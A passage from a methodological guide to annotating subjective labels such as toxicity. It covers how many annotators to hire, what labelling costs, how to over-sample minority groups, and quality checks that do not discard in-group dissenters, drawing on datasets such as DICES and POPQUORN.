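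A team doing descriptive labelling should use annotators' answers about their beliefs to check that its pool covers a range of views, not to remove people whose views it dislikes. Racist beliefs predict ratings of anti-Black posts so well that screening people by those beliefs comes close to choosing the labels in advance. A prescriptive project has a better reason to exclude someone whose beliefs prevent them from applying its rule, but it can test this directly by giving candidates practice posts and checking their labels against the rule.

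A team should not treat one annotator's rating as the view of their whole group. A single in-group annotator has a 20% chance of calling the greeting toxic, and if they do, the dataset will show the group as objecting to it. Recruiting in proportion to the population makes this mistake easy. POPQUORN has an average of 8.7 ratings per comment, so a typical comment has only about one from a Black annotator. A team with few in-group annotators should assign several of them to the same posts about their group, instead of spreading them one to a post.

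## Deciding how many annotators to hire and what it costs

A team that wants several in-group annotators on each post has to decide how many, and its budget limits the choice. If it collects *K* labels for each of *N* posts, it pays for *N* × *K* labels, so a budget of 30,000 labels can cover 10,000 posts with three labels each or 750 posts with 40 each.

Most projects collect three to five labels per post. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to a 2008 paper on crowdsourced labels, which was not about testing finished models. With three labels, two careful annotators can outvote a careless one, but three labels give almost no information about groups of annotators. If 10% of the annotator pool is in-group, 73% of posts with three labels will have no in-group label.

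### How many people it takes to see a difference on one post

Five annotators are too few to establish a group difference, even if both groups are included. Suppose two in-group and three out-group annotators label the greeting. The clearest sign of a group difference would be for both in-group annotators to answer "not toxic" and the other three "toxic". But if two of the five answered "not toxic" for reasons unrelated to their group, there would still be a one in ten chance that they were the two in-group members. Researchers usually want the probability of such a coincidence to be below 5%, so no set of five labels can meet their standard.

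The number of people required depends on the size of the gap. If a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other would call the post toxic, the number needed from each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The term in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary. For shares of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

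| Share of each group that says "toxic" | Gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 385 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 95 |
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | 21 |
| 20% and 70% | 50 points | 12 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The last row describes the greeting, and the formula is only a rough guide for groups that small. A team that tests many posts separately also has to expect false alarms. If it tested 1,000 posts on which the groups did not differ, about 50 would still appear to show a difference.

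### Spreading the question over many posts

Teams usually want to know how two groups differ on a kind of post, such as posts containing a reclaimed slur, rather than on one particular post, so they can combine labels from many posts. If the average gap is 10 points, 77 posts with five labels each from both groups would supply the 385 labels needed per group, provided that every label came from a different person.

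In practice each annotator labels many posts, so the labels are not independent and the team needs more of them. If each person gives *m* labels, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, the formula from the previous section. The table uses POPQUORN's *ρ* of about 0.24 and assumes this value also holds for yes-or-no labels.

| Labels from each person | People needed per group | Labels needed per group |
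|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 151 | 755 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 99 | 4,950 |

The team needs fewer annotators if each one labels more posts, but this effect shrinks quickly. It needs at least 93 people per group however many posts each person labels, because it cannot tell from extra posts whether a strict annotator is typical of the group.

Combining posts also has the drawback described earlier, that opposite differences on different posts cancel out. The team should decide which posts belong together before it looks at the labels.

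### DICES and its 123 raters

DICES is one of the very few datasets with enough labels per item to study these questions directly. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) began with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For DICES-350, one part of the dataset, they chose 350 conversations, about half of which earlier raters had judged unsafe.

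The recruitment target was 120 Americans, 10 for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. 123 people took part, and each rated all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about the last reply in each conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

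Because everyone rated the same conversations, differences between groups cannot come from the groups having seen different material, as happened with the Hindu annotators in Measuring Hate Speech. However, the median time per conversation was two minutes, so each rater needed about 12 hours to complete the set. In a companion set, DICES-990, 173 raters in India and the United States each rated only some of the 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

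The study planned equal cells but ended up with unequal ones. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Thirteen were multiracial, a group the plan had no cell for. A team that needs equal groups should check the work as it arrives and keep recruiting until each cell is full.

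Even DICES has too few raters per group to detect moderate differences between groups on a single conversation. Its four planned racial and ethnic groups ended up with 21 to 25 raters each, enough to detect a gap of about 40 points. Pooling all 350 conversations gives a better estimate of the average gap. But if DICES raters vary in strictness as much as POPQUORN's did, a group of 23 who rate every conversation provides about as much information as 95 independent labels, enough to detect an average gap of about 20 points.

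Hiring more raters also does not settle whose judgement should count. An in-house safety expert labelled each conversation too, and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. Most of these were conversations that the expert called unsafe and the majority called safe. A hundred raters make the majority view clearer, but a team enforcing a safety policy might still prefer the expert's label.

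### Dividing a fixed budget

Several teams have used simulations to work out how best to divide a fixed number of labels between *N* and *K*. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) generated artificial labels with a spread similar to that of real datasets. It then created artificial model A, which answers as people do, and model B, which is the same except that its answers are slightly distorted. A good test set should show that A is better, so the researchers looked for the combinations of *N* and *K* that did this most reliably.

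The researchers found that five to ten labels per item were too few for many common measures, and as many as 100 could be worthwhile even though it meant labelling fewer items. With 1,000 items, a test needed at least 25 labels on each to distinguish the models by mean absolute error, which is how far a model's average answer lies from people's average answer. The best balance between items and labels per item depended on the measure. When the researchers counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to people's average answer, adding items helped more than adding labels, because small changes in an item's average rarely change which model wins.

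These figures cannot be used directly as the number of people to hire. In the simulations *K* is also the number of answers each model gives to each item, so some of the benefit of a large *K* comes from sampling the models more often. The researchers also treated every label as independent, as if no annotator had labelled more than one item. Under the same assumption, Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that 1,000 labels in total could be enough for each of their datasets on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item.

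In May 2026, some of the same researchers dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They built artificial datasets by sampling whole raters from real datasets, so that a strict rater stayed strict on every item. The real datasets were DICES-350 and a set of 107,620 social media comments, split into batches of 20, with the same five people labelling every comment in a batch. The table shows the smallest total number of labels that distinguished the models when the researchers altered 30% of model B's answers, and the best number of labels per item at that total. "Distance" is the mean absolute error between a model's spread of answers and people's, and "accuracy" compares only the most common answers.

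| Dataset and measure | Ignoring raters' habits | Including raters' habits |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, distance | 1,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 5,000 labels, 40 per item |
| Comments, distance | 500 labels, 9 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |
| Comments, accuracy | 500 labels, 1 per item | 2,500 labels, 1 per item |

Annotators' habits made the tests less certain throughout, and for the comments they raised the number of labels needed. The increase from 40 to 100 labels per item in DICES is less certain than it looks, because it appeared for distance and one similar measure but not for accuracy, and 100 was the largest number the researchers tried. They also tested only multiples of 20 above ten, and some of the differences between neighbouring values are probably due to chance. The results do support using dozens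 of labels per item when the aim is to compare a model with the full range of opinion.

A thousand labels at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because the researchers had altered model B's answers at random across all items. A real model may do well in general but badly on reclaimed slurs, and ten conversations could easily include no examples of them. The team therefore needs enough items to cover every kind of text it cares about, even if fewer were enough in the simulation.

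One label per comment was best for accuracy, which agrees with a theorem in *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The theorem applies to comparing the accuracy of two yes-or-no classifiers when the labels are noisy versions of a correct answer. In that case, it is best to label as many items as possible once each.

To see roughly why, suppose a single label matches the majority view 70% of the time, so the majority of three labels matches it 78% of the time. When two classifiers are compared, using three labels per post makes the better one's measured lead about 1.4 times as large, which halves the number of posts needed. But each post costs three times as much to label, so the total cost is about 1.5 times as high. This calculation does not help a team that wants to know what a minority thinks, because it treats minority answers as noise. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn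 and Welty (2026) advise using more items to check a model against the majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

### What carries over to training data

All of these studies concern test sets, which researchers use to compare finished models. In training data, the figure for each post can be less exact, because a classifier learns from many similar posts at once. If 500 greetings like the one in the example each have a label from a different person, the classifier can learn roughly what share of people object to such greetings. It also learns from 500 different wordings, instead of learning about a single wording very precisely from 500 labels on one greeting.

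This is a reason to prefer many posts with few labels for training, and Homan and colleagues cite work from 2014 that gave the same advice. But the advice has limits, as Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) showed in *Quantity vs Quality* by training classifiers on handwritten digits with controlled errors added to the labels. The more errors there were, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones. Unlike a digit, the greeting has no correct label, but a similar problem arises when opinions are evenly split and the classifier is given only "toxic" or "not toxic".

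Annotators' personal habits affect both kinds of data. If three workers label the whole training set, the classifier will learn their personal standards, and adding more posts will not correct this. If the pool of annotators is one-sided, no way of dividing the budget will correct it.

It therefore makes sense to buy more labels for each test post than for each training post. With 30,000 labels, a team could put three on each of 8,000 training posts and 40 on each of 150 test posts. If 120 people, half of them in-group, each labelled 50 test posts, every test post would have 20 labels from each group. The team could then detect a gap between the groups of about 40 points on a single post, or an average gap of about 13 points over the whole test set, again using POPQUORN's figure for strictness.

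### Working out the cost

Pei and Jurgens report that they paid POPQUORN's annotators $12 an hour, and that the median annotator took 13 minutes to rate 50 comments. At $16 an hour, those 13 minutes would cost $3.47, or about 7 cents per label.

| Posts | Labels per post | Total labels | Pay for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | about $2,100 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | about $27,700 |
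| 750 | 40 | 30,000 | about $2,100 |

Longer tasks would cost more than POPQUORN's, in which annotators answered one question about each comment of at most 100 words. At POPQUORN's wage, a two-minute DICES rating would cost 53 cents. All 43,050 ratings in DICES-350 would cost about $23,000, or $66 per conversation, including about $3,500 for the 19 raters whose work the team discarded. The hourly rate matters less than the length of the task. Tattle's rate of $13.50 an hour, which is generous by Indian standards, would lower POPQUORN's cost per label only to about 6 cents.

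Pay for labelling is only part of the cost. Suppose a team hires 400 annotators to give 75 labels each and wants half of them to be in-group. If 10% of applicants belong to the group, the team must screen about 2,000 people to find those 200. The platform fee and staff costs below are assumptions that a team should replace with its own figures.

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 30,000 labels | $2,080 |
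| Instructions and practice | 400 people for 5 minutes | $533 |
| Screening | 2,000 people for 2 minutes | $1,067 |
| Replacing discarded annotators | 18% extra, as in DICES-350 | $672 |
| Platform fee | One third of all payments above | $1,451 |
| Staff time | 80 hours at $40 | $3,200 |
| Total | | $9,003 |

The labels account for less than a quarter of the total cost. Finding one in-group annotator costs about $5.33, the price of 77 labels, unless the platform already has data on people's backgrounds and can invite them directly. Eighty hours of staff time would be too little for a project that holds workshops or discusses guidelines with a community.

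These fixed costs affect how many labels to request from each person. To measure an average gap of 10 points, hiring 99 people for 50 labels each would cost about $475 per group in instructions and labelling. Hiring 129 people for eight labels each would give the same precision for about $244. If each person also costs $5.33 to find, the cheapest number of labels per person rises to about 17. A team that needs 30,000 training labels will have to request more from each person, but it should still avoid giving most of the work to a handful of fast annotators.

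### Crossing traits

The example divides annotators into two groups. A team that wants to compare, say, older Black women with younger Black women needs enough people in every combination of traits, and each new trait multiplies the number of combinations.

| Traits crossed | Cells | People at 10 per cell | People at 21 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 age groups × 4 ethnic groups | 12 | 120 | 252 |
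| Also 2 genders | 24 | 240 | 504 |
| Also 3 political leanings | 72 | 720 | 1,512 |
| Also whether a target of online abuse | 144 | 1,440 | 3,024 |

With 21 people per cell, a study can detect a difference between two cells on a single post only if it is at least 40 points, so the figures in the last column are not excessive.

Most teams can balance each trait separately instead of filling every cell. A balanced pool of 120 people can have 60 men and 60 women, 40 people in each age group, 30 in each ethnic group and 40 of each political leaning. This is good enough for comparing men with women or one ethnic group with another, but poor for studying combinations of traits. Measuring whether the gap between two ethnic groups differs between men and women takes about four times as many people as measuring the gap itself with the same precision. Aroyo and colleagues limited their traits for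 this reason, and describe their 12 cells as a simplified picture of the population. A team should fully cross only the traits whose combination it has a specific reason to study, such as age and politics if a pilot suggests they interact.

### Proportionate samples, equal quotas and over-sampling

After choosing its groups, a team must decide how many annotators to recruit from each. A proportionate sample matches each group's share of the population, as POPQUORN's did. Equal quotas recruit the same number from every group, which was the plan for DICES-350. Over-sampling recruits more people from a small group than its population share would give, and the team then reweights the labels to estimate what the whole population thinks.

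Suppose again that the group is 10% of the population and the team can afford 400 annotators for one post. The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for three designs when opinion within each group is close to evenly split, which gives the widest margins.

| In-group and out-group annotators | In-group's view | Gap between groups | Population's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 360 (proportionate) | ±15.5 | ±16.3 | ±4.9 |
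| 100 and 300 (over-sampled) | ±9.8 | ±11.3 | ±5.2 |
| 200 and 200 (equal quotas) | ±6.9 | ±9.8 | ±6.3 |

Moderate over-sampling is worthwhile here because moving 60 places from the majority to the minority makes the in-group's view much clearer and reduces precision about the population by only 0.3 points. Equal quotas are best for comparing the two groups, but the improvement over the middle row is smaller and the extra in-group annotators may be expensive to find.

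The team reweights the labels by dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. In the middle row, in-group annotators are 10% of the population and 25% of the sample, so each of their labels counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. Each out-group label counts as 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. If 20% of the in-group and 70% of the out-group call the greeting toxic, the raw labels are 57.5% "toxic". Weighting raises this to 65%, the correct figure for the population.

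Over-sampling lets a team measure the minority's view, but reweighting then returns the minority to its original share of the vote, so the gold label is still "toxic". Without reweighting, equal quotas would give a small group as much influence as a large one and reverse the gold label, as in the first worked example. Reweighting also cannot make up for a group that has no annotators, or make a few unusual volunteers representative.

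Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had a language model rate texts from POPQUORN and used a small number of human ratings to correct the model's average for each age group. They started with a random sample of human ratings, used a program to identify the annotators for whom the model was least accurate, and collected more ratings from people like them. To avoid distorting the averages, they gave a rating half the weight if it had twice the chance of being selected.

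For the offensiveness task, this method collected an average of 25.8 ratings from people aged 50 or over, compared with 21.6 under random sampling. The average error for this group fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but the average across all three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0, so the error for the two younger groups more than doubled. On the politeness task, the older group's error fell further, from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average across all groups rose again. Mehrotra and colleagues say that they were aiming for targeted improvements, and they achieved them. With such a small budget, though, a simple quota for the older group might be safer than letting an algorithm move annotators between groups.

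### Sending only contested posts to a larger pool

Many posts are plainly harmless or abusive, so collecting 40 labels on each would be wasteful. Maurer and colleagues suggest that some items need more annotators, or a more carefully chosen set, while different groups agree on others. They also worry that requiring many labels per item could exclude researchers with little money.

A team can therefore collect a few labels on every post and send only the contested posts to a larger pool. Suppose it starts with six labels on each of 10,000 posts and finds that 2,000 are contested. Bringing those 2,000 up to 40 labels each takes the total to 128,000 labels, which cost about $8,900. Collecting 40 labels on every post would cost $27,700.

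The saving depends on identifying the posts that the groups disagree about, and a first round drawn mostly from one group can miss them. If only 10% of the pool is in-group, six annotators drawn at random will agree unanimously about the greeting nearly 8% of the time, almost always that it is toxic. Three annotators from each group will agree unanimously less than 2% of the time. The scarce in-group annotators should therefore take part in the first round, at least for posts about their group, not only when others disagree.

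The team also has to choose how much disagreement is enough to send a post to the larger pool. A post that 90% of people find harmless will still get at least one "toxic" label from six people 47% of the time, so sending on every split would use up much of the saving. Requiring at least two people on each side would reduce that to 11%, but the mixed panel of six would then miss about 16% of posts like the greeting. A sensible compromise is to send on any post where at least two people are on each side or the in-group and out-group majorities differ.

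Software might also pick out contested posts before anyone labels them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) examines ways to do this for arguments that appeal to values, including training a model directly on whether annotators disagreed. Such a model can learn only from the disagreements in its training data. If outsiders had labelled that data and agreed that reclaimed slurs are offensive, the model would predict no disagreement about the greeting.

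Whichever method it uses, the team should also send the larger pool a random sample of the apparently uncontested posts. Collecting 34 extra labels for each of a hundred such posts would cost about $240 and show how often the first round missed a disagreement. The team should calculate each contested post's final share from the new labels alone. It selected those posts because their first labels were split, so including those labels would make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

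## Checking consistency without discarding minority views

A team that has paid extra to include in-group annotators can still exclude them when it checks the labels. Most quality controls compare each annotator with the others, or with an answer the team has already accepted, and treat a mismatch as poor work. This flags people who answer without reading, but it also flags careful readers who see a post differently from the majority, whom a team usually diversifies its pool to include.

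### Why teams reward agreement

*Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania and Taylor, 2023) draws on interviews with 16 people who build AI systems and a survey of 44. These practitioners had thoughtful views about annotators' backgrounds but rarely planned their data collection around those backgrounds, which they blamed on operational barriers. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, reports that many AI teams still resist diverse annotator pools because they fear that subjectivity will make their models less reproducible. Kapania worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

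For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten North American researchers with experience of labelling projects. Most of those who had managed annotators calculated agreement between annotators and tried to raise it. Several doubted that high agreement meant correct labels, but they needed it for other people to accept their data.

One interviewee had labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The annotators could not agree whether an exchange full of interruptions counted once or three times, so the team switched to longer passages to increase agreement. The team could then no longer count how often speakers repeated a stereotype, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common such choices are, but this case shows that a team can improve its agreement score by measuring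 something less useful.

Published papers give little information about these decisions. Wang and colleagues found no clear account of quality checks for 69 of their 135 hate speech datasets. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) that papers often don't report agreement figures or how teams settled disputes.

### Test questions, thresholds and outlier removal

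A test question is a post whose answer the team has fixed in advance. Twelve of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed used tests of some kind, either before annotation began or hidden within it. The method assumes that every careful annotator would give the expected answer. If a team used the greeting as a test question and expected "toxic", 80% of in-group annotators would fail.

Requiring a perfect score on test items can exclude careful annotators, even when the items are clear-cut. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label hate speech twice, with eight clear-cut test items across the two rounds. Of the 28 people who finished, 22 gave the expected answer every time, and the analysis left out the other six. Agreement was similar with and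 without them. Even if all 28 gave the expected answer 97% of the time, each would have a 22% chance of missing at least one of the eight items, so a perfect-score rule would exclude about six of them.

The teams behind ten of the surveyed datasets relied instead on earlier clients' judgements, selecting annotators by measures such as approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. If one client rejects a worker's honest dissent, that worker may therefore lose later jobs too. Munir and colleagues report that some workers guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. These workers may stay in the pool but stop giving minority answers, and the team will probably not notice.

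An agreement threshold removes anyone who differs too often from the majority. Suppose each annotator labels 50 posts, 15 of them like the greeting, and the team removes people who match the majority on fewer than 75%. The majority calls those 15 posts toxic. In-group annotators match the majority on 20% of them and out-group annotators on 70%, while both groups match it on 90% of the other posts. On average, in-group annotators will match the majority on 69% of the 50 posts and out-group annotators on 84%. The rule would remove about 90% of the in-group and 4% of the out-group, so a pool that began as 10% in-group would end up about 1% in-group.

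Annotators who are removed may also lose their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, even though low agreement across a whole project more often points to unclear instructions or posts.

Other teams use a statistical model to find outliers. One such model, MACE, estimates both the correct label for each post and how often each annotator answers carelessly. It assumes one correct label per post, so it counts systematic dissent as carelessness. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested MACE on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held different views on some items. MACE's estimates of the annotators' competence correlated at 0.58 with their true competence. The correlation was 0.81 for the team's own model, NUTMEG, which allows each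 group to have its own correct label.

The simulation suited NUTMEG because every member of the simulated minority held the same view. In a real group, whose members disagree, the model would still tend to keep the group's prevailing view when it differs from the majority's, but it would tend to treat the 20% of in-group annotators who object to the greeting as careless.

Nine of the surveyed datasets kept their annotators but discarded the posts on which the annotators disagreed. This also raises agreement, but it removes the posts on which a diverse pool would have made a difference.

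### Discussion and expert adjudication

Discussion can resolve a disagreement that comes from missing information. If one annotator recognises a song lyric and tells the others, the others may change their labels for a good reason. Munir and colleagues cite research on conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of hate speech and local experts had to discuss the context to settle it. Wang and colleagues prefer meetings to majority voting because a vote leaves the reasons for a disagreement unexamined. Twenty-four of their datasets involved such meetings, but only ten of the teams mentioned revising the guidelines as a result.

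Having annotators discuss labels until everyone agrees is riskier. It assumes that people change their labels because they have learned something. An in-group annotator facing four outsiders may give in because the others are more senior, or because repeatedly explaining the same word is tiring. The dataset will show complete agreement either way. That agreement also cannot show whether the question was clear, since the annotators no longer answered independently.

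A team can keep the benefits of discussing disagreements by collecting everyone's labels and reasons before the meeting and letting people leave it still disagreeing. It should then record who changed their labels. If in-group annotators made nearly all the changes and cited no new facts, the meeting probably silenced them.

In expert adjudication, someone presumed to know more than the annotators decides the label for disputed posts. This makes sense when the label depends on a written rule and the adjudicator knows that rule well. When the label records opinions, adjudication replaces several people's views with one person's. In 27 of the surveyed datasets, teams brought in annotators from outside the original pool to settle labels.

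The outcome of adjudication depends heavily on whom a project considers an expert. According to Munir and colleagues, projects often recognise formal qualifications and overlook experience. They cite a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago in which community members saw aggression in more posts than student annotators did. If the students had adjudicated, they would have overruled many of the community members' aggression labels. The example also shows that in-group annotators are not always more lenient, although they are with the greeting.

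### Telling a dissenter from a careless annotator

In the table, two annotators label ten invented posts, then label the same posts again two weeks later. T means "toxic" and N means "not toxic".

| Post | Majority | Dissenter, first time | Dissenter, second time | Random annotator, first time | Random annotator, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greeting with reclaimed slur | T | N | N | T | N |
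| 2. Greeting with reclaimed slur | T | N | N | N | N |
| 3. Joke with reclaimed slur | T | N | T | N | T |
| 4. Joke with reclaimed slur | T | N | N | T | T |
| 5. Lyric with reclaimed slur | T | N | N | N | T |
| 6. Threat | T | T | T | T | N |
| 7. Threat | T | T | T | N | N |
| 8. Direct insult | T | T | T | T | T |
| 9. Football result | N | N | N | T | N |
| 10. Recipe | N | N | N | N | N |

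In the first round, both annotators match the majority on five posts out of ten, so a threshold for agreement with the majority would keep both or remove both. But in the second round, the dissenter repeats nine of ten answers and the random annotator only five. The dissenter also disagrees with the majority on only one kind of post, whereas the random annotator labelled a threat non-toxic and a football result toxic.

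Researchers call this check intra-annotator agreement or test-retest reliability. NLP projects rarely use it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### How often people repeat their own answers

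Real annotators are much less consistent than the invented dissenter. In the bilingual study, 22 people labelled 96 posts twice, at least two weeks apart. On average, they repeated 74.5% of their answers. The most consistent person repeated 91.6% and the least consistent 20.0%. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so the lowest figure suggests a mix-up more than carelessness.

*Consistency is Key* applied the same check to four tasks, with 16 American crowd workers and 50 texts per task. The team chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

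| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer | Share of disagreement from lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (bilingual study) | 64.2% | 74.5% | 29% |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

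In the first row, two people disagree on 35.8% of posts, while one person contradicts their own earlier answer on 25.5%. If each person has a stable leaning on each post and their answers vary by chance around it, this variation accounts for 25.5 of the 35.8 points, and lasting differences between people account for the other 10.3, or 29% of the disagreement.

This should make a team cautious about treating every disagreement as a difference in perspective. On difficult posts, most disagreement seems to come from individuals who would answer differently on another day. A single dissenting label is therefore weak evidence of a minority view, while a pattern of dissent across repeated or similar posts is much stronger evidence. The percentages are rough because both samples were small and anyone who remembered an earlier answer would seem more consistent than they were.

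Careful annotators can also be inconsistent. A person who finds a post borderline may honestly answer either way. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that annotators' understanding of a concept changes as they work, so some later answers may be better considered than the first.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual texts by looking at whether annotators agreed with one another and whether they repeated their own earlier answers. When annotators disagreed with one another, the text would be subjective if they repeated their own answers, and ambiguous, difficult or poorly labelled if they contradicted them. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their categories did not match the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.26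 for offensive language. Repeated labels are therefore better for checking whether an annotator is reliable than for explaining why people disagree about a post. The result also gives reason to doubt adjudicators who think they can tell why people disagreed about a post by reading it.

The number of repeats affects how well a consistency check separates random answers from typical ones. Suppose a team repeats ten posts and removes anyone who gives the same answer both times on fewer than eight. About 5% of people who answer by tossing a coin would pass, but about half of annotators with the typical consistency of 74.5% would fail. With 40 repeats and a pass mark of 26, about 4% of the coin-tossers would pass and about 6% of typical annotators would fail. At POPQUORN's pay rate, 40 extra labels cost about $2.80 per person.

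The repeats should come at least two weeks after the first labels, so that people do not answer from memory. Some annotators will not return. Two of the 30 people recruited for the bilingual study dropped out, and in the four-task study only 16 of the 30 who began completed everything. The team should not treat the people who leave as unreliable, because their consistency has not been checked.

### Checks for what repetition misses

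An annotator who labels every post "not toxic" will always give the same answer when a post is repeated. A worker who secretly pastes the posts into a language model may also be very consistent, and two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees struggled to prevent this. The team therefore needs other checks, but none of them requires treating the majority's view of disputed posts as correct.

Test questions work well if no reasonable person would dispute the answers. The team can choose equal numbers of plainly abusive and plainly harmless posts on which all its pilot annotators, in-group and out-group, agreed. It should also allow a few mistakes. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who always answered "not toxic" would score five and fail, as would about 95% of people who guessed at random. Fewer than 1% of annotators who are right 97% of the time would fail.

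Response times can show that an annotator did not read a post. An answer one second after a long post appears is suspicious whoever gives it. The cutoff for response times should depend on the length of the text, not on how quickly other people answered, because an in-group annotator may recognise a phrase at once and someone working in a second language may need much longer than average.

Written reasons show whether people who chose different labels were answering the same question. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, those who gave the same type of reason were very likely to choose the same label. Judging toxicity is a different task, but reasons could be useful there too. If one annotator writes "He is threatening her" and another writes "they are friends joking", they imagined different situations. An annotator who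 writes "Nobody should use that word" is taking a position that more information might not change. The team should ask everyone for reasons on the same sample of posts, because asking only dissenters would give them more work and a reason to stop dissenting.

A team should also compute agreement within groups and between them. On posts like the greeting, two in-group annotators agree 68% of the time and two out-group annotators 58%, but an in-group and an out-group annotator agree only 38% of the time. The overall average would hide this difference. Raw percentages are more useful here than alpha, which would be close to zero within each group, as explained earlier.

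To check that such a gap is not due to chance, the team can repeatedly shuffle the annotators into random groups of the same sizes and see how often an equally large gap appears. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a similar comparison for their measure of polarisation, and estimate that it typically needs no more than 20 annotators per comment. That is probably enough to detect a gap as wide as the greeting's, but not a subtle one.

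Finally, the team should count how many raters from each demographic group its checks remove. The uneven removal of Black and Latine raters from DICES-350 involved too few people to prove that the checks were unfair, but such a pattern is a good reason to read some of the rejected work before discarding it.

### When consistency matters and when to stop

Munir and colleagues criticise machine learning for valuing the uniform application of rules above people's experience. But applying rules uniformly also protects people. A law or a platform policy should treat similar posts alike, and users cannot follow a rule if they cannot predict how moderators will apply it. If a platform's policy allows reclaimed slurs between friends, the Black user who wrote the greeting depends on annotators applying that policy even when they dislike the word.

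If in-group annotators fail a prescriptive project's practice posts more often than other annotators do, the team should ask them why before excluding anyone, because they may have found a case that the rule handles badly. The people responsible for the policy should hear any objections to the rule, even if the labels have to follow the current version.

Before stopping a project because of low agreement, a team should find out why annotators disagreed. The causes that Harvey and colleagues distinguish include annotators ignoring the instructions, instructions leaving the answer open, and posts containing too little information. The greeting without its conversation is an example of the last cause. Retraining annotators would not help, so the team should show them the conversation or drop the post. For disagreement that comes from people's values, Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions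 or categories. That suits a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive one it could remove the differences the team set out to record.

Vague questions take the least work to find in a pilot. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used a pilot of about 50 examples to find gaps in its guidelines before five people labelled each text. It argues that the remaining disagreements were not due to unclear guidelines, partly because all five annotators gave different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five categories would all differ only about 4% of the time. Repeated labels and written reasons would have been a better test.

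A prescriptive project should stop if trained annotators still apply the rule differently after the team has revised it and supplied the missing context. No single value of alpha can settle this, but it can help to ask a small comparison group for their own opinions on the same posts. If the annotators applying the rule agree with each other no more than this group does, the rule is not guiding them, as happened with the one-sentence definition in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

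A descriptive project should not stop merely because people disagree. It should stop if many annotators fail the uncontroversial questions, or if their reasons show that they understood the task differently. It should also stop if people contradict their own earlier answers about as often as they contradict one another, because the labels then contain almost no lasting differences of opinion to record. In any of these cases, the team should pay the annotators for their completed work and return to the pilot.

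## Combining labels and predicting the views of absent annotators

A team can recruit in-group annotators, keep their dissenting labels through every quality check, and still lose their views when it combines the labels. Suppose three in-group and three out-group annotators label a joke that contains a reclaimed slur. All three out-group annotators and one in-group annotator call the joke toxic, and the other two in-group annotators do not. The table shows four ways to combine these six labels. The last row assumes the in-group makes up 13% of the population.

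| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 4 of 6 say "toxic" | Toxic |
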